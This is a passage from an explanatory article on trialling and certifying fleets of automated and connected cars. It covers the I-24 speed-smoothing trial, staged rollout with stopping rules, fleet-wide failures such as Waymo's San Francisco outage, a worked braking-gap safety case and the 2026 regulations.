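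The researchers also kept the speed setting between 32 and 117 km/h, and no more than 8 km/h above or 24 km/h below the car's recent average speed. A trained human driver sat in every car.

A central server sent the cars target speeds over the mobile network, as *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) explains. The server relied partly on traffic data about three minutes old. The cars didn't exchange messages with one another.

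Each day, most of the fleet ran one version of the software while a few cars tried out the next.

| Day | Main fleet | Trial group | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Over 80 cars on ordinary cruise control | 5 cars with the learned controller | Slow response to commands, missing target speeds |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars | None listed |
| Wednesday | Over 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 cars | Server offline for about 10 minutes, some eastbound cars classed as westbound |
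| Thursday | Over 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 cars with a repair for the server fault | Server slow or silent |
| Friday | 100 cars with the learned controller | None | None listed |

The server faults are the most relevant to other fleets. Every car depended on the same server, so checking the cars individually would not have shown what happens when the server stops responding.

### How certain the effect is

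In simulation, the controller improved fuel economy by 9.1% in a congested scene where one car in 25 used it. The road trial has no equivalent figure because nobody could observe the same rush hour without the controlled cars. Traffic also varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and the weather was bad on Tuesday, the obvious day to use.

Jang and colleagues used 276 cameras along 6.8 kilometres of road to compare vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. Those close behind varied less in speed and had lower estimated fuel use. In slower traffic on Friday morning, their speeds and accelerations were also less scattered. The measure of scatter was 10.23 for vehicles within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This measure grows with the square of the area that the data points cover, so the area was about 16% smaller for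 the closer vehicles.

The pattern is consistent with the controlled cars smoothing the traffic, but it has other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly. Because the fuel estimate is a rate at each moment, those vehicles could have burned less fuel per second without burning less per kilometre. The controlled cars also kept to assigned lanes, so the vehicles near them may already have differed from the rest. Each 50-metre distance band contains over 2.5 million data points, but they all come from three mornings, two of which had server faults. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

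Randomly choosing which mornings to run the controllers would give much better evidence. The cameras could support a longer trial, since *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same stretch of freeway.

Such comparisons are easier on a closed track. In an earlier experiment that Jang and colleagues describe, 21 people drove in a circle until waves formed, and then one car switched to a hand-written controller. Variation in speed fell by 50% to 80%, and fuel use fell by 20% to 40%. But a ring with no exits or lane changes is far simpler than a motorway.

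### No joint training on the full-size cars

The hundred cars ran copies of a policy trained with only one controlled car at a time. The same group had earlier tested four cars with learned controllers on I-24, and the estimated energy saving from that trial, about 11%, also came from simulation. Neither trial used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train the cars together.

The group did try joint training in a simulation of a Californian motorway, where a tenth of the cars used the learned policy. This cut fuel use by 25% without reducing throughput. Jointly trained controllers have since been used on the real I-24 to set the speed limits shown to drivers, as *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) reports. This is useful evidence that such policies can run on public infrastructure, but people still do all the steering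 and braking.

The Nashville trials therefore provide little evidence about whether five cars that learned to take turns at a roundabout would do so safely at full size. Beerwerth, Smith, Candela and their colleagues tested their jointly trained policies on model vehicles, so full-size cars need a separate trial.

### From the track to the street

A team can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by giving the software control gradually. The table shows one possible sequence for a five-car fleet, with an example stopping rule for each stage.

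| Stage | Who drives | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | People, while the software records the commands it would have given | A replay of those commands ends in a collision |
| Closed track | The software, with a safety driver in each car | Cars touch, or one needs more room to stop than the filter predicted |
| Two cars on one public route | The software, with safety drivers | A safety driver has to prevent a collision |
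| Five cars on the same route | The software, with safety drivers | The cars block one another, or one fault affects several cars |
| The same five cars without safety drivers | The software, with remote staff | A car blocks traffic for more than two minutes |
| More cars or more streets | The software, with remote staff | Any safety measure falls below its agreed limit |

Shadow mode puts nobody at extra risk, but it reveals little about how the cars cooperate. If C's software would have entered the roundabout but its human driver waited, the recording can't show how A would have reacted. Engineers can partly fill this gap by loading the recorded moment into a simulator, giving all five cars the commands their software proposed, and letting the scene continue for a few seconds.

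Safety drivers can't prevent every failure. A person may need a second to react, and at 14 m/s a car covers 14 metres in that time. If the fleet drives with gaps of two metres because it relies on messages, the safety driver can't help when a message is wrong. The first public trials should therefore use gaps that a human driver could handle, and each later reduction needs its own test.

If a fleet grows from five cars to twenty on the same streets, each car meets other fleet cars almost five times as often per kilometre, so a low collision rate with five cars may be a poor guide to the rate with twenty. It makes sense to add cars and streets at separate times, so that engineers can tell which change caused a new problem.

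A stopping rule should include a safe way to stop the cars. Because they share their software, a serious fault in one is usually a reason to take them all out of service. Halting them where they are could block the road, so they should finish their trips or park out of the way, and the team should practise this in advance.

### When every car fails at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

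In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, and one car can stop several times. The authority also reports 63 manual retrievals and says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

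The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A fleet that depends on remote help can therefore lose its connection when it needs the most help.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 cars each need help once an hour, and each request takes one remote worker a minute. The worker is busy for 20 minutes of every hour and can usually answer at once. Then suppose the lights go out and every car needs help after each five minutes of driving. The worker can still answer only one request per minute, so each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It drives for 5 of those minutes and waits for the other 15. On average, 15 of the 20 cars are stopped, although the software in each one is working as designed.

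Neither testing one car nor measuring the fleet's average reliability would reveal this. If each of 20 cars is out of action 1% of the time and their faults are independent, at least five are out together only about 1/730,000 of the time. If the faults all have the same cause, the whole fleet is out together 1% of the time, although each car's record looks the same as it would with independent faults.

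Waymo has had other failures that affected many cars or led to wider restrictions. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of its cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 and blocked traffic. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* adds that some cars had to be towed and that nobody was injured.

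In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into work zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). A stopping rule for shared software should likewise pause the same kind of driving everywhere, because a fault found in one place can exist wherever the software runs.

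Cars in a connected fleet also share weak points such as the radio link, the map and the clock that timestamps their messages. The safety filter can be another: if it makes every car brake when its messages get too old, jamming a single radio channel can stop the whole fleet inside the roundabout. It might be better for the cars to widen their gaps, leave the roundabout using their own sensors and then park, but only a test can show whether they can do this.

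A shared-failure test should affect all the cars at once, with only as many remote staff on duty as the service will have. Engineers can cut the mobile network, switch off the traffic lights or send every car the same faulty map. They should then record how many cars are blocking traffic after ten minutes, whether an ambulance can get through, and how long it takes to clear the road.

Repairs can create the same risk. Waymo responded to the power cut with a fleet-wide update that makes its cars cross dark junctions more decisively. A mistake in such an update would reach every car. Updating a few cars first limits the damage, but the fleet then temporarily runs two versions of the software, and engineers have to test whether cars running different versions cooperate.

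### Building a safety case for a fleet

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a precise claim, such as "These five cars can carry passengers around this roundabout without safety drivers, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h." Its writers then divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each one with tests, measurements or proofs.

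A safety case for a single car covers things like detecting pedestrians, braking and coping with a broken sensor. A fleet needs all of that for every car, plus evidence for claims about the group:

- The cars keep clear of each other with the radio link that they really have, including when messages are late or missing.
- They agree on who goes first, even during an update when some cars run older software.
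- They rarely block one another, and someone can clear a standoff within an agreed time.
- A fault that affects the whole fleet leaves the road passable for emergency vehicles.
- The evidence still applies when the fleet grows.

A proof like the one for the Backup-Horizon filter can support the first claim, but each assumption in the proof needs evidence, such as brake measurements from the actual cars.

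Road mileage alone can't replace this argument, because five cars covering 800 km a day would need about eight years without a crash to show they match the average US driver's crash rate.

### One claim and its evidence

Suppose the developers want to claim that C will not hit A from behind if A brakes suddenly. They first have to state the conditions under which the claim holds. Both cars drive at up to 14 m/s in the same lane. C's newest message from A is at most 0.4 seconds old, and C brakes if the message reaches that age before a newer one arrives. C needs another 0.1 seconds to react. C's brakes provide at least 5.5 m/s² of deceleration, and A's provide at most 6.5 m/s².

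The gap has to cover the delay and the difference between the two braking distances:

14 · (0.4 + 0.1) + 14² / (2 · 5.5) − 14² / (2 · 6.5) = 9.7 metres

If the developers assumed that both cars braked at the fleet's average of 6 m/s², the two braking distances would cancel out and the calculated safe gap would be 7 metres. That is 2.7 metres too short for the worst pair of cars, so the evidence has to cover the weakest and strongest brakes in the fleet as well as the average.

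| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| C brakes when its data is 0.4 seconds old | Message logs from the real route, and track tests with the radio switched off | C keeps driving on older data |
| C brakes at 5.5 m/s² or more | Tests of every car with worn tyres, a full load and a wet road | One car brakes less strongly |
| A brakes at 6.5 m/s² or less | Tests with new tyres on a dry road, including the factory emergency brake | The emergency brake exceeds the limit |
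| The filter enforces the 9.7-metre gap | Software checks on each car and replays of recorded drives | One car still uses an old setting |
| Together, these are enough | Emergency stops on a track with messages delayed by 0.4 seconds | The cars touch, or the remaining gap is much smaller than predicted |

Twenty successful stops on a track would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of such stops succeed. They are much more useful as a check on the formula that predicts the remaining gap. If its predictions are accurate in all twenty stops, engineers have a better reason to trust it at speeds and brake settings they haven't tried.

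The claim leaves out crashes in which A hits something and stops almost instantly. The document has to either require a gap of about 25 metres or argue that such crashes are rare enough to accept. An independent reviewer should look for omissions like this, since people who want to launch a service may not look hard enough.

The argument also has to stay true after launch. If one car later brakes at only 5 m/s² in a test, either that car has to leave service until a mechanic repairs it, or the whole fleet has to keep larger gaps.

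### What the rules require in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems. It takes effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). To ensure that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, manufacturers must test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audits, monitor cars in service and record data. The regulation also prescribes methods for testing and assessment (王, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 2026).

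China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan drafted the global technical regulation for automated driving systems together. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard with more detailed requirements for cars that drive themselves under some conditions, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In June, that standard was in the approval process and included standardised test scenarios, 王 writes. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

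In the United States, carmakers traditionally certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California approves robotaxi services in steps. A company needs permits from the DMV, and the state's Public Utilities Commission sets separate requirements for a free pilot service and for a paid service (CPUC, 2026). After the San Francisco power cut, the DMV said it was also working on new regulations. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

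UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to provide a safety case but doesn't prescribe particular road tests or pass marks. A developer can therefore include evidence about how its cars cooperate, and an assessor can ask for it.

The main requirements that Xinhua and 王 list for the UN regulation don't include a test of several automated cars together. The detailed test methods could still include one, but a fleet developer can't assume that approval of each car covers how the cars cooperate. California's reporting rules have a similar limitation because they count each long stop separately. Ten cars stuck at ten junctions give the same total as ten cars blocking the only road to a hospital.

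Regulators could add a fleet test without creating a new kind of approval. For example, they could require the five cars at the roundabout to clear it after losing their radio link, while a human-driven car enters and an ambulance approaches. According to 王, China's contribution to the UN regulation already included data from trials in which cars cooperated with roadside equipment, so there is some experience to build on.
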